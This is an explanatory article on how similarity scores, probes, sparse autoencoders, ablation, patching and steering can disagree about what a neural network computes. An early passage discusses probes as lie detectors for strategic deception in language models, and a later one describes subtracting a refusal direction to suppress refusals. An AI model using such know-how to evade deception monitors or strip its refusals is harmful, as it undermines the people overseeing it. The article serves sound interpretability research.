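# When representational similarity and causal role diverge in neural networks

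## What does it mean to compare a network's internals, and to intervene on them?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations, which researchers can study in two ways. They can gather observational evidence by recording the intermediate numbers and looking for patterns, such as whether two parts of the network arrange the same inputs in similar ways, or whether the numbers can be used to predict a fact about the input. They can also gather interventional evidence by changing the numbers while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions about how the network works.

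The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with 27 million parameters, solves hard Sudokus by repeatedly revising an internal state until a solution settles. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained simple classifiers on that state to predict properties such as whether the current solution breaks a rule in some row, column or sub-grid. By the last step, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time. Yet deleting the directions they relied on hurt performance about as much as deleting random directions. Ablating the whole state at every step lowered accuracy per cell by 19.3%, so the state as a whole did matter. It contained information about broken rules, but the directions that revealed this information had no special importance for solving the puzzle. The network may never use the information in that form, or it may hold further copies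 elsewhere.

Someone checking a model's safety might look for deception instead of a Sudoku rule. Classifiers of the same simple kind are a candidate lie detector for language models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work in which they picked out strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a random deceptive case a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Scores that high make an alarm look feasible, but the HRM result shows why they can't support a developer's claim that deleting the classifier's direction leaves the model unable to act on an intention to deceive. HRM also writes out no reasoning steps, which, as Rodrigues and Kang point out, removes the most accessible audit trail and leaves the checker with little but the internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws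 the general distinction between information that is merely represented and information that enters the computation that follows.

### Layers, activations and directions

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list, which goes to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. Researchers can run many inputs through a network and stack one layer's activations into a matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Nearly every observational method starts from such a matrix.

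Language models today are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate activation for each token at each layer. Its layers work by addition, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information already at each token's own position. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and an experimenter can add to the sum or subtract from it just as the layers do.

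An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, so we can talk about directions in that space. For example, if the activation is h = (2, 1, 0) and the direction is w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, then the dot product h·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 measures how far the activation extends along w. Many methods assume that a concept such as "this request is harmful" corresponds to one such direction, and that a larger dot product means more of the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation, well supported for some concepts and wrong for others.

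### Comparing two sets of activations

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, which concerns networks' outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns their intermediate activations. Outputs are easier to compare because if column 3 of one classifier's output means "cat", it means "cat" in the other classifier too, and a researcher can compare the columns directly. Neuron 3 of one network need not correspond to neuron 3 of another, so a representational measure needs a rule about which differences to ignore. The measures in common use differ mainly in that rule.

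Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought centered kernel alignment, or CKA, to the comparison of networks. They took an idea from neuroscience: instead of matching neurons with neurons, ask of each network which inputs it treats as alike, then compare the answers. Let X and Y be two activation matrices recorded on the same inputs, with the average of each column subtracted. The product XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ is the same table for the other layer. Linear CKA measures how well the two tables line up:

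CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Rotating a layer's activations (which here includes reflecting them or reordering neurons) or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change linear CKA, but scaling a single neuron can. Suppose two layers each receive four inputs, *dog*, *cat*, *car* and *bus*. Layer A has one neuron, which is +1 for the animals and −1 for the vehicles. Layer B has that same neuron and a second, unrelated one, which is +1 for *dog* and *car* and −1 for *cat* and *bus*. The CKA between A and B is 0.71, and it stays at 0.71 if we rotate layer B's activations or double all of them. Tripling only the second neuron lowers it to 0.11, even though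 layer B still contains an exact copy of layer A.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to respond to this kind of uneven stretching. They observed that networks trained from different random starting points tend to develop similar large directions, so the relative size of directions carries information that a measure should keep. Some measures ignore every invertible linear transformation, meaning any mixing and stretching of the neurons that a second transformation could undo. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure cannot distinguish one full-rank set of activations from another when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In their tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks where earlier indexes failed.

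Procrustes distance works on the activations themselves. It asks how close one set can come to another if the researcher may rotate it freely:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

Before computing Procrustes distance, researchers usually center both matrices and scale each to norm 1. If the widths differ, they pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. A distance of 0 then means a perfect fit, and about 1.41 means the two sets have nothing in common. For the toy layers the distance is 0.77, and tripling the second neuron raises it to 1.17. CKA shifts the same way but more sharply, because it squares the strength of each shared direction, while Procrustes distance adds the strengths unsquared.

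Canonical correlation analysis is the older method that Kornblith and colleagues set out to improve on. It finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It gives the toy layers the maximum score of 1 both before and after the stretch. The same two layers can thus count as identical, fairly similar or quite different, depending on the measure, and none of these measures tests what either layer does for the output.

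### Reading single activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

Similarity scores say nothing about what an activation contains. For that, researchers most often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activation as its input. For a yes-or-no property a linear probe computes

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where w is a learned direction, b a learned offset, and g a function that squeezes the result into a probability. The researcher collects activations with known labels, fits w and b on some of them and reports accuracy on the rest. If accuracy is high, the property is decodable. Logistic regression, which adjusts w to reduce prediction error, is one standard way to find the direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare it with a cruder recipe, difference-of-means: average the activations for the "yes" cases,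 average those for the "no" cases and subtract.

A probe's high accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because a flexible enough probe can memorize nearly any set of labels. Barez and colleagues describe the usual check, a control task in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A small difference suggests that the high accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity.

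A probe finds only what its trainer thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without labels. The motivation is that individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, often several times as many as there are neurons, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

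h ≈ ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction from the dictionary. Each zᵢ is its strength on the current input, which a small encoder network computes from h, and for most i it is zero. A direction together with its strength is an SAE feature. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes total feature strength, which pushes the SAE to use few features. Training also fixes the length of each dᵢ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

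To find out what a feature stands for, people (or, increasingly, language models) read the texts on which it is strongest and write a label, such as "legal language", so the label is a summary of observations. The SAE's reconstruction is also incomplete, and the part of the activations it misses has no feature or label. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

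### Removing, swapping and adding

To intervene on a network, an experimenter changes an activation partway through a run and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Any resulting change in the output is evidence about the activation's causal role, meaning how later computation and output would differ if the activation were different. The interventionist theory of causation defines an intervention formally, and these experiments do not always meet its conditions.

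Ablation removes something. The target may be a whole layer's output, one attention unit, a direction or an SAE feature, and the experimenter has to decide what to leave in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the target to zero. It is simple, but a zero may be a value that the network never meets in normal use.
- Mean ablation substitutes the target's average over many inputs, which keeps its typical level and discards whatever was particular to this input.
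- Resampling ablation substitutes the value from another input, drawn at random, so that the replacement is at least one that the network does produce.

To ablate a single direction w of length 1, the experimenter subtracts the activation's extent along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

With the earlier numbers, h·w was 2, so h′ = (2, 1, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The dot product of h′ with w is zero, and a probe that uses w alone now gives the same answer for every input. Other directions may still carry the same information, which is why *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing one direction doesn't test whether the network needs that information. The paper also warns that researchers often rescale each neuron before they train a probe, and unless they convert w back to the original scale, they ablate a different direction from the one whose accuracy they reported.

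Removing anything does some damage, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a good control for networks trained on nested brackets. It compares the effect of removing the probe's directions with the effect of removing the same number of random directions at the same layer. Rodrigues and Kang used this kind of comparison in the Sudoku case. The arithmetic is similar for SAE features. Tiwari and colleagues subtract zᵢdᵢ from the activation for each feature they want to remove and leave the rest unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

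In activation patching, the experimenter takes an activation from one run and puts it into another run at the same layer and position. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and we want to know where in the network the choice of country takes effect. The scores in this example are invented.

The prompt about France is the clean prompt. The experimenter also needs a corrupted prompt that differs only in the respect under study. "The capital of Italy is" works if each country name is a single token, so that the positions match. The experimenter then measures the model's answer with a single number, usually a difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token. Here, that number is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

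On the clean run the experimenter saves the activation at every layer and every token, and the score comes out at +4. On the corrupted run it is −4. Now the model processes the Italy prompt again, but when the computation reaches layer 10, the experimenter overwrites the activation at "Italy" with the one saved at "France". Nothing else changes by hand. The later layers compute from the altered state, and the score rises to +3. The share of the gap that this one patch closed is

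recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) ≈ 0.88

A value near 1 means the patch almost fully restored the clean answer, and a value near 0 means it had almost no effect. The value can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean score, or fall below 0 if it pushes the answer further in the wrong direction.

The experimenter repeats this for every layer and every token to get a grid of recovery values. Some of these values are known in advance. Patching "The", "capital" or "of" has no effect at any layer, because activations in this kind of model depend only on the current and earlier tokens, which are the same in both runs. Patching the country token before the first layer gives exactly 1, because only that token differs between the prompts. Patching the last token after the final layer also gives exactly 1, because the model computes its prediction from that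 activation. The informative values are those in between. For example, if recovery falls sharply at the country token after layer 15 while it rises at "is", the relevant information has moved from one token to the other around that depth. The grid doesn't show whether that information was "France", "Paris", or something vaguer that favors one answer over the other.

An experimenter can also do the reverse and place an activation from the Italy run into the France run. This tests how much the clean answer depends on the state, whereas the earlier swap tested how much the state can restore. Given a candidate direction w, the experimenter can patch more narrowly by transferring only the activation's component along w.

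Steering adds something. The experimenter picks a direction v and a strength α and computes

h′ = h + αv

usually for every token the model generates. The direction can come from a probe, from an SAE feature or from a difference of means. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers average the activations for requests that a model refuses, subtract the average for matched requests that it fulfills, and use the result as v. Adding it can strongly increase refusals and subtracting it can strongly reduce them, though the details vary between models. Nothing in the formula keeps h′ within the range of activations that real inputs produce, and how far a steered or ablated network resembles the ordinary one is a problem in its own right.

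| Tool | Question it answers | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Do two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as alike? | Whether any later computation depends on the shared pattern |
| Procrustes distance | How closely does one set of activations fit another after the best rotation? | Whether the remaining mismatch would alter an output |
| Canonical correlation | Which directions in two layers vary together across inputs? | How large those directions are, and whether either network uses them |
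| Linear probe | Can a simple classifier predict this property from the activation? | Whether the network uses the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which few learned directions nearly add up to this activation? | Whether the network computes with those directions, and what the remainder contains |
| Ablation | Does the output change when this part is gone? | If nothing changes, whether a copy or another component filled in |
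| Activation patching | Does a state from one run carry its answer into another run? | Which part of the state did the work, and how later layers used it |
| Steering | Does a push along this direction change behavior? | Whether the direction drives the same behavior on ordinary inputs |

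## Why can internal geometry and function come apart?

None of the similarity formulas include the next layer's weights, which determine what a network does with its activations. A similarity score can therefore be badly misleading, as a layer with just two neurons shows.

### A two-unit example

In the stretched toy layer, unit 1 separates animals from vehicles (±1) and unit 2 separates *dog* and *car* from *cat* and *bus* (±3). Across the four inputs, the units are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9. Suppose the network's task is to tell animals from vehicles and its output is the value of unit 1, so the output weight on unit 2 is zero.

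Let X be the activation matrix of the intact layer. Because the units are uncorrelated, XᵀX has 4 and 36 on its diagonal (four inputs times each variance) and zeros elsewhere. Now set unit 1 to zero for every input and call the result Y. Only the 36 survives in YᵀX and YᵀY, so

CKA(X, Y) = 36² / (√(4² + 36²) × 36) = 9/√82 ≈ 0.99

The output is now zero for every input, so the network can no longer distinguish a dog from a bus, but the similarity score is still nearly perfect.

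Removing unit 2 instead leaves only layer A from the earlier comparison, so CKA is again 0.11 (exactly 1/√82), even though no output changes. Procrustes distance is also larger for the harmless removal (1.17) than for the harmful one (0.32). Canonical correlation is 1 for both removals, so it can't distinguish the two.

If the variance of unit 2 were v instead of 9, CKA would be v/√(1 + v²) after the harmful removal and 1/√(1 + v²) after the harmless one. CKA would therefore rank the removals correctly for any v below 1, but only because the unit that matters would happen to have the larger variance. Experiments are needed to determine how often CKA misleads on real networks.

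Probe accuracy doesn't show which distinction the network uses either. A probe trained to separate *dog* and *car* from *cat* and *bus* will be right every time, because unit 2 encodes that distinction. A probe trained to separate animals from vehicles will also be right every time, even though the network uses only one of the two distinctions.

In linear algebra terms, unit 2 lies in the null space of the readout, the set of changes to a layer that don't affect the output. *Constraints on neural redundancy* describes a larger case, in which ten numbers that summarize neural activity determine the two components of a cursor's velocity. Eight of the ten dimensions are null, so activity can vary along them without affecting the cursor. Any linear readout with fewer outputs than inputs has such directions. A similarity score over the whole layer mixes them with the directions that affect the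 output, and weights each direction by how much activity varies along it.

### Large and small signals in trained networks

Training does not always make important signals large. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which a small network learned to report two separate features of its input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network got both right on every held-out example, and in both cases the last step was a linear classification from the final hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

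The imbalance also appears in comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a relative of CKA that correlates two networks' tables of pairwise similarities. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less in geometry than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs, even though they were closer to one another in what they computed.

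Learning order explains part of the mismatch between geometry and function. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap without closing it. The rest of the mismatch arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map converts into one another. For example, there are several ways to draw the intermediate boundaries for XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and each discards different information about the input. Two networks can therefore give all the same answers on a hard task while sharing little geometry.

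The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), warns that sparse autoencoders may inherit the bias, since their training penalizes squared reconstruction error, which favors high-variance features. Interventions can inherit it too, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with an observational tool. A successful intervention can therefore confirm that a feature matters without revealing the features the tool missed.

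The similarity scores are still meaningful. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the easy feature does drive part of the behavior, and the two-task network looks like the easy-task network because they share a computation. But this similarity doesn't mean that all of their computation is shared.

### One function, many hidden geometries

So far the geometry has given too much weight to some signals and too little to others. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that the problem goes deeper, because the function a network computes may hardly restrict its hidden geometry at all. They studied a two-layer linear network,

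ŷ = W₂W₁x

in which W₁ turns the input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, and the product stays the same:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

Q transforms the hidden layer, and the second layer's weights compensate. If Q triples unit 1 and divides unit 2 by three in the toy network, cutting the output weight on unit 1 from 1 to ⅓ keeps every output unchanged. Before the change, the dot product of *dog* with *car* was 8 and that of *dog* with *cat* was −8. Afterwards they are −8 and 8, so *dog* now resembles *cat* and is opposed to *car*. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 18/82, or 0.22, even though the two networks compute the same function.

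Q alone does not cover every case, because real tasks also leave some properties of the input unused. Braun and colleagues divide the possible directions in the input into those relevant to the task, those that vary in the training data but don't matter for the task, and those that never vary in the data. They then derive every hidden layer that is compatible with a perfect fit (meaning the lowest training error the network can reach):

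H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX

Here X holds the inputs and H the hidden activations, with one column per input. The factor √S VᵀX is the task-relevant part of the inputs, rescaled, and PᵢX is the irrelevant part. Q can now be any matrix that keeps the relevant directions distinct. Γ₁ can be almost any matrix, provided the second layer can still cancel the irrelevant part's contribution. To show how loose these constraints are, Braun and colleagues took a task with 16 items in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on) and chose weights that solved the task while arranging the items' hidden activations in the outline of an elephant.

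The perfect solutions fall into four classes, depending on what else the weights minimize. The similarity matrix HᵀH in the table below contains the dot products that CKA starts from.

| Class of solution | What it minimizes besides training error | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solution | The size of the overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | No |
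| Minimum representation-norm solution | Hidden activations plus output weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | All the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |

Least-squares solutions are general solutions that also ignore input directions absent from the training data. This restricts what the network does on new inputs, but the hidden geometry on the training inputs can vary as much as before. In the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden layer can still rotate, but rotation preserves dot products, so every member of a class has the same similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call such geometry task-specific, and geometry that depends on the particular choice of weights task-agnostic. The two classes generally have different matrices. In the hierarchy task, minimizing the representation norm gave a matrix that reflected the hierarchy, while minimizing the weight norm gave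 a matrix that combined the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. Two networks with the same function can therefore get an imperfect similarity score even when both have task-specific geometry.

In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved the weights in a random walk among perfect solutions. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well one network's activations predicted another's by linear regression depended mainly on the class of solution and only slightly on whether the functions matched. A linear decoder fitted at the start of the walk also lost accuracy quickly, although the network's outputs stayed the same. A probe reused after further training can therefore fail even if the behavior it was meant to track hasn't changed.

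Networks used in practice are nonlinear, and nobody has fully described their solutions. Braun and colleagues still showed that similar freedom exists. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then optimized its weights so that the hidden activations of 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. This did not change the predicted digit for any image in the training set.

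That experiment preserved the network's predicted labels but not necessarily its exact outputs. Other changes preserve the outputs exactly. The hidden neurons were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so an experimenter can scale up a neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights by the same factor. The experimenter can also duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, like unit 2 in the toy example. Braun and colleagues found that such changes were enough to replace a task-specific similarity matrix with a task-agnostic one.

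### What pushes geometry toward the task

These constructions prove that function and geometry can diverge, but not that they usually do. Kornblith and colleagues observed that separately trained networks often end up with similar geometry, so something must favor some solutions over others. Braun and colleagues tested several possible explanations. They ruled out generalization, because networks with task-agnostic geometry can generalize just as well, and then considered robustness to noise.

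If the noise is in the inputs, the expected error of a linear network that fits its data perfectly is

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Input noise passes through both layers, so only their product matters, and Q drops out. The best networks are the least-squares solutions, whose hidden geometry is nearly arbitrary.

Noise in the weights is different, because it strikes each layer separately. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error for P training inputs is

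(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant)

Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², and they all have the same similarity matrix. In the toy network, this sum is 40 + 1 = 41. The lowest sum that still gives the right outputs is 4. Reaching it means shrinking unit 1's activations to ±0.71, raising its output weight to 1.41 and eliminating unit 2. Pressure toward robust weights would therefore remove unit 2, the unit that made CKA misleading.

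The digit networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Braun and colleagues compared networks trained from small initial weights with altered versions that computed the same function. When noise was added to the weights, the versions with rescaled, duplicated or useless neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. When noise was added to the inputs, the only harmful alteration was a change to how the first layer responds to input directions absent from the training data.

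Ordinary training choices can make networks that do the same task look different and networks that do different tasks look alike, even when no one adds noise or designs the weights to mislead. Gradient descent often leads to solutions with small weights, as does explicit regularization, which penalizes large ones, but this tendency depends on how training starts. In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) analyzed linear networks trained to convergence on the same task and found that their similarity matrices could match or differ depending on the scale of the random initial weights. Wide networks trained on two different tasks looked different, as they should, when the initial weights were small, but looked alike when the initial weights were large. A wide network that starts with large weights can fit its task without learning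 task-specific geometry.

Some results also tie geometry directly to outputs. A language model computes the score of each possible next token as the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. Suppose two such models with final activations of the same width give identical probabilities on all inputs, and each model's token vectors span the whole space. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain that the models' final activations must then be related by an invertible linear map. This constrains the geometry, but the map is another Q, so CKA can still vary even though canonical correlation is unaffected.

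Even this constraint holds only when the probabilities match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, while no linear map relates their final activations. In their construction, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same answer, so the arrangement of the other answers hardly affects the probabilities and can differ between the models. Similarly, they found that some image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset performed about equally well with quite different final activations.

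*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) shows that when the outputs are fixed, the geometry of earlier layers is constrained to the degree that later layers preserve distances. The toy readout does not preserve distances along unit 2 because it reduces every difference there to zero, so unit 2 is free to vary.

### What each result assumes about the reader

The case for treating geometry as evidence about function rests on what someone could extract from it. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make the connection exact for linear CKA. Choose a target z, which assigns one number to each input, such as +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. For an activation matrix X with M inputs, find the decoder weights w that maximize

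(1/M) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²

This objective rewards agreement with the target and penalizes large weights, and the weights that maximize it are w = Xᵀz/(Mb). The other layer's decoder is found the same way, and the dot product of the two decoders' outputs measures how well they agree. Harvey and colleagues proved that averaging this agreement over random targets that are uncorrelated across inputs and equal in variance, and then normalizing it, gives linear CKA.

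The theorem also explains why CKA failed in the toy example. A decoder for animals and vehicles draws on unit 1, and a decoder for the other distinction draws on unit 2. Because of the penalty on weights, each decoder's output grows with the variance of its unit, so the second decoder's output is nine times as strong as the first's. Agreement is calculated by multiplying the outputs of two decoders, so the ratio becomes 81 to 1. After unit 1 is removed, the decoders for animals and vehicles don't agree at all, but they had contributed only 1/82 of the total. The score of 0.99 is correct as an average over all targets, but it is a poor guide to the one target that this network computes.

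Harvey and colleagues also define the agreement for a single chosen target, and for the animal–vehicle target it would distinguish the harmful removal from the harmless one. Procrustes distance is less closely tied to decoding. If it is small (after suitable normalization), the decoders' outputs must also differ little on average, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

The CKA result assumes a linear decoder that is biased toward small weights and fitted separately to each layer. It also counts every target equally, including those the network never computes. Harvey and colleagues state the premise behind such analyses, which is that whatever a linear decoder can extract is readily accessible to the layers immediately downstream. They call decoding accuracy a proxy for function, though perhaps an imperfect one.

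Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, go further and derive functional similarity from representational similarity. They define both in terms of information. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X are representationally similar if neither adds anything about X once the other is known:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X are representationally similar if neither adds information about X once the other is known, and functionally similar for a task Y if the same is true of Y. When the input completely determines the correct answer, Y is a function of X, so a representation that adds nothing about X also adds nothing about Y. Representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity for every such task. The converse fails because two representations can carry the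 same information about Y while keeping different irrelevant details. Almudévar and Ortega extend the result to usable information, meaning what a limited family of predictors can extract, provided that composing any two maps in the family gives another map in the family.

They tested the theory on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which means training a small map from a layer of one network into the rest of another, and checked how much of the second network's accuracy remained. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the chance that at least 95% of the accuracy remained. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept high accuracy, as the theory allows. The tests included no transformers, and compared convolutional networks only with each other and simpler networks only with each other.

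The theorem is consistent with the toy example, in which a layer scores 0.99 but has lost its function. It applies only when each representation preserves everything in the other, and the layer without unit 1 does not meet that condition. Almudévar and Ortega score imperfect matches by the share of variance that each layer can reconstruct in the other, taking the lower of the two shares. Removing unit 1 gives a score of 9/10, and the output needs the missing tenth. When the score is even slightly below 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular task.

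Even a perfect similarity score doesn't guarantee that the network will behave the same way, because "functional" here refers to an ideal readout or one fitted for the purpose. Suppose we swap the two units of the toy layer, so that each carries the other's values. A swap is a reflection, so CKA between the original and swapped layers is exactly 1 and Procrustes distance is exactly 0. The swap loses no information, and a refitted readout would work perfectly. But the network's existing readout still uses the value of unit 1, so it now classifies the car as an animal and the cat as a vehicle. It gets two of the four inputs right, which is no better than chance.

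A network's next layer has fixed weights that respond to some directions in its input and ignore others, so a newly trained decoder can find information that the layer doesn't use. Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the principle that decodable information is strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents the "decoder's dictum", and argue that it is false. Visual categories, for example, are decodable across much of the human visual system, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that only some of those representations predict how people categorize what they see. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in artificial networks trained to count objects, a probe could read the count from some final-layer activations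 even though patching them no longer changed the answer.

A system can also use information that no simple decoder finds. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. Each intermediate state contains the information required for the next step, but in a form designed to be hard to read. Such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar practical limits may lead neural networks to use simpler formats. That would help explain why probes and similarity scores work as often as they do, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work for any particular network.

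Recording more activations doesn't necessarily show what an edit to them would do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that when an edit moves activations in a direction absent from the differences between recorded activations, the recordings may not determine even the sign of the edit's effect. An experimenter with access to the whole model can instead make the edit and measure its effect.

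## Does a CKA score track what a network does?

A hand-built layer can have any geometry, so only tests on trained networks can show how often CKA misleads in practice. Researchers alter activations or collect networks that differ, then check whether CKA changes when function does. The score can stay high after a function is lost, and it can fall while the function is intact. The results also depend on how function is measured. CKA tracks function better in studies that use the accuracy of a newly trained probe than in studies that use the network's own performance.

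### When CKA stays high and function is lost

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) judged similarity measures as statisticians judge tests. A good measure should respond to changes that affect a network's function (sensitivity) and remain stable under changes that don't (specificity). Most of their experiments used BERT, a transformer language model whose base version has 12 layers with 768 neurons each.

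Ding and colleagues tested sensitivity by deleting principal components from a layer's activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They deleted the smallest first and worked upward, training probes along the way to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable when the distance between the original and altered activations, as measured by the score, exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different random seeds.

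In BERT's last layer, CKA did not cross that threshold until 97% of the components, about 745 of 768, were removed. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance crossed its threshold with about 85% of components removed, when accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the activations, crossed with about 55% removed, when accuracy was still 75%.

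The formulas for CKA and Procrustes distance explain why CKA reacts so late. Let λᵢ be the variance of the activations along component i. If we delete some components and compare the result with the original, the two measures reduce to

CKA = √(sum of λᵢ² over the kept components / sum of λᵢ² over all components)

Procrustes distance = √(2 − 2√(sum of λᵢ over the kept components / sum of λᵢ over all components))

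CKA squares the variances, so a few large components can outweigh many small ones. Suppose one component has variance 10 and ninety others have variance 0.1 each. Deleting all ninety removes 47% of the total variance, but CKA only drops from 1 to 0.996. Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.74, more than halfway to its maximum of 1.41. Ding and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of singular values, and add that CCA has the opposite problem because it ignores their size.

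This insensitivity to size makes CCA less specific. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another that differed only in its random seed. Projection-weighted CCA placed layer 7 of the first model further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first. CKA could tell the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance fell between the two measures and could separate layers that were at least four or five apart.

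Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into benchmarks. For each collection of networks or layers, they took the most accurate member as a reference and measured every other member's distance from it in geometry and in function. The table shows the rank correlation between the two distances. A correlation of 1 means the members fall in the same order by both distances, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

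| What varied | How function was measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's seed and layer depth | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT's seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model's accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
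| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image classifier's seed | Model's accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | Not computable |

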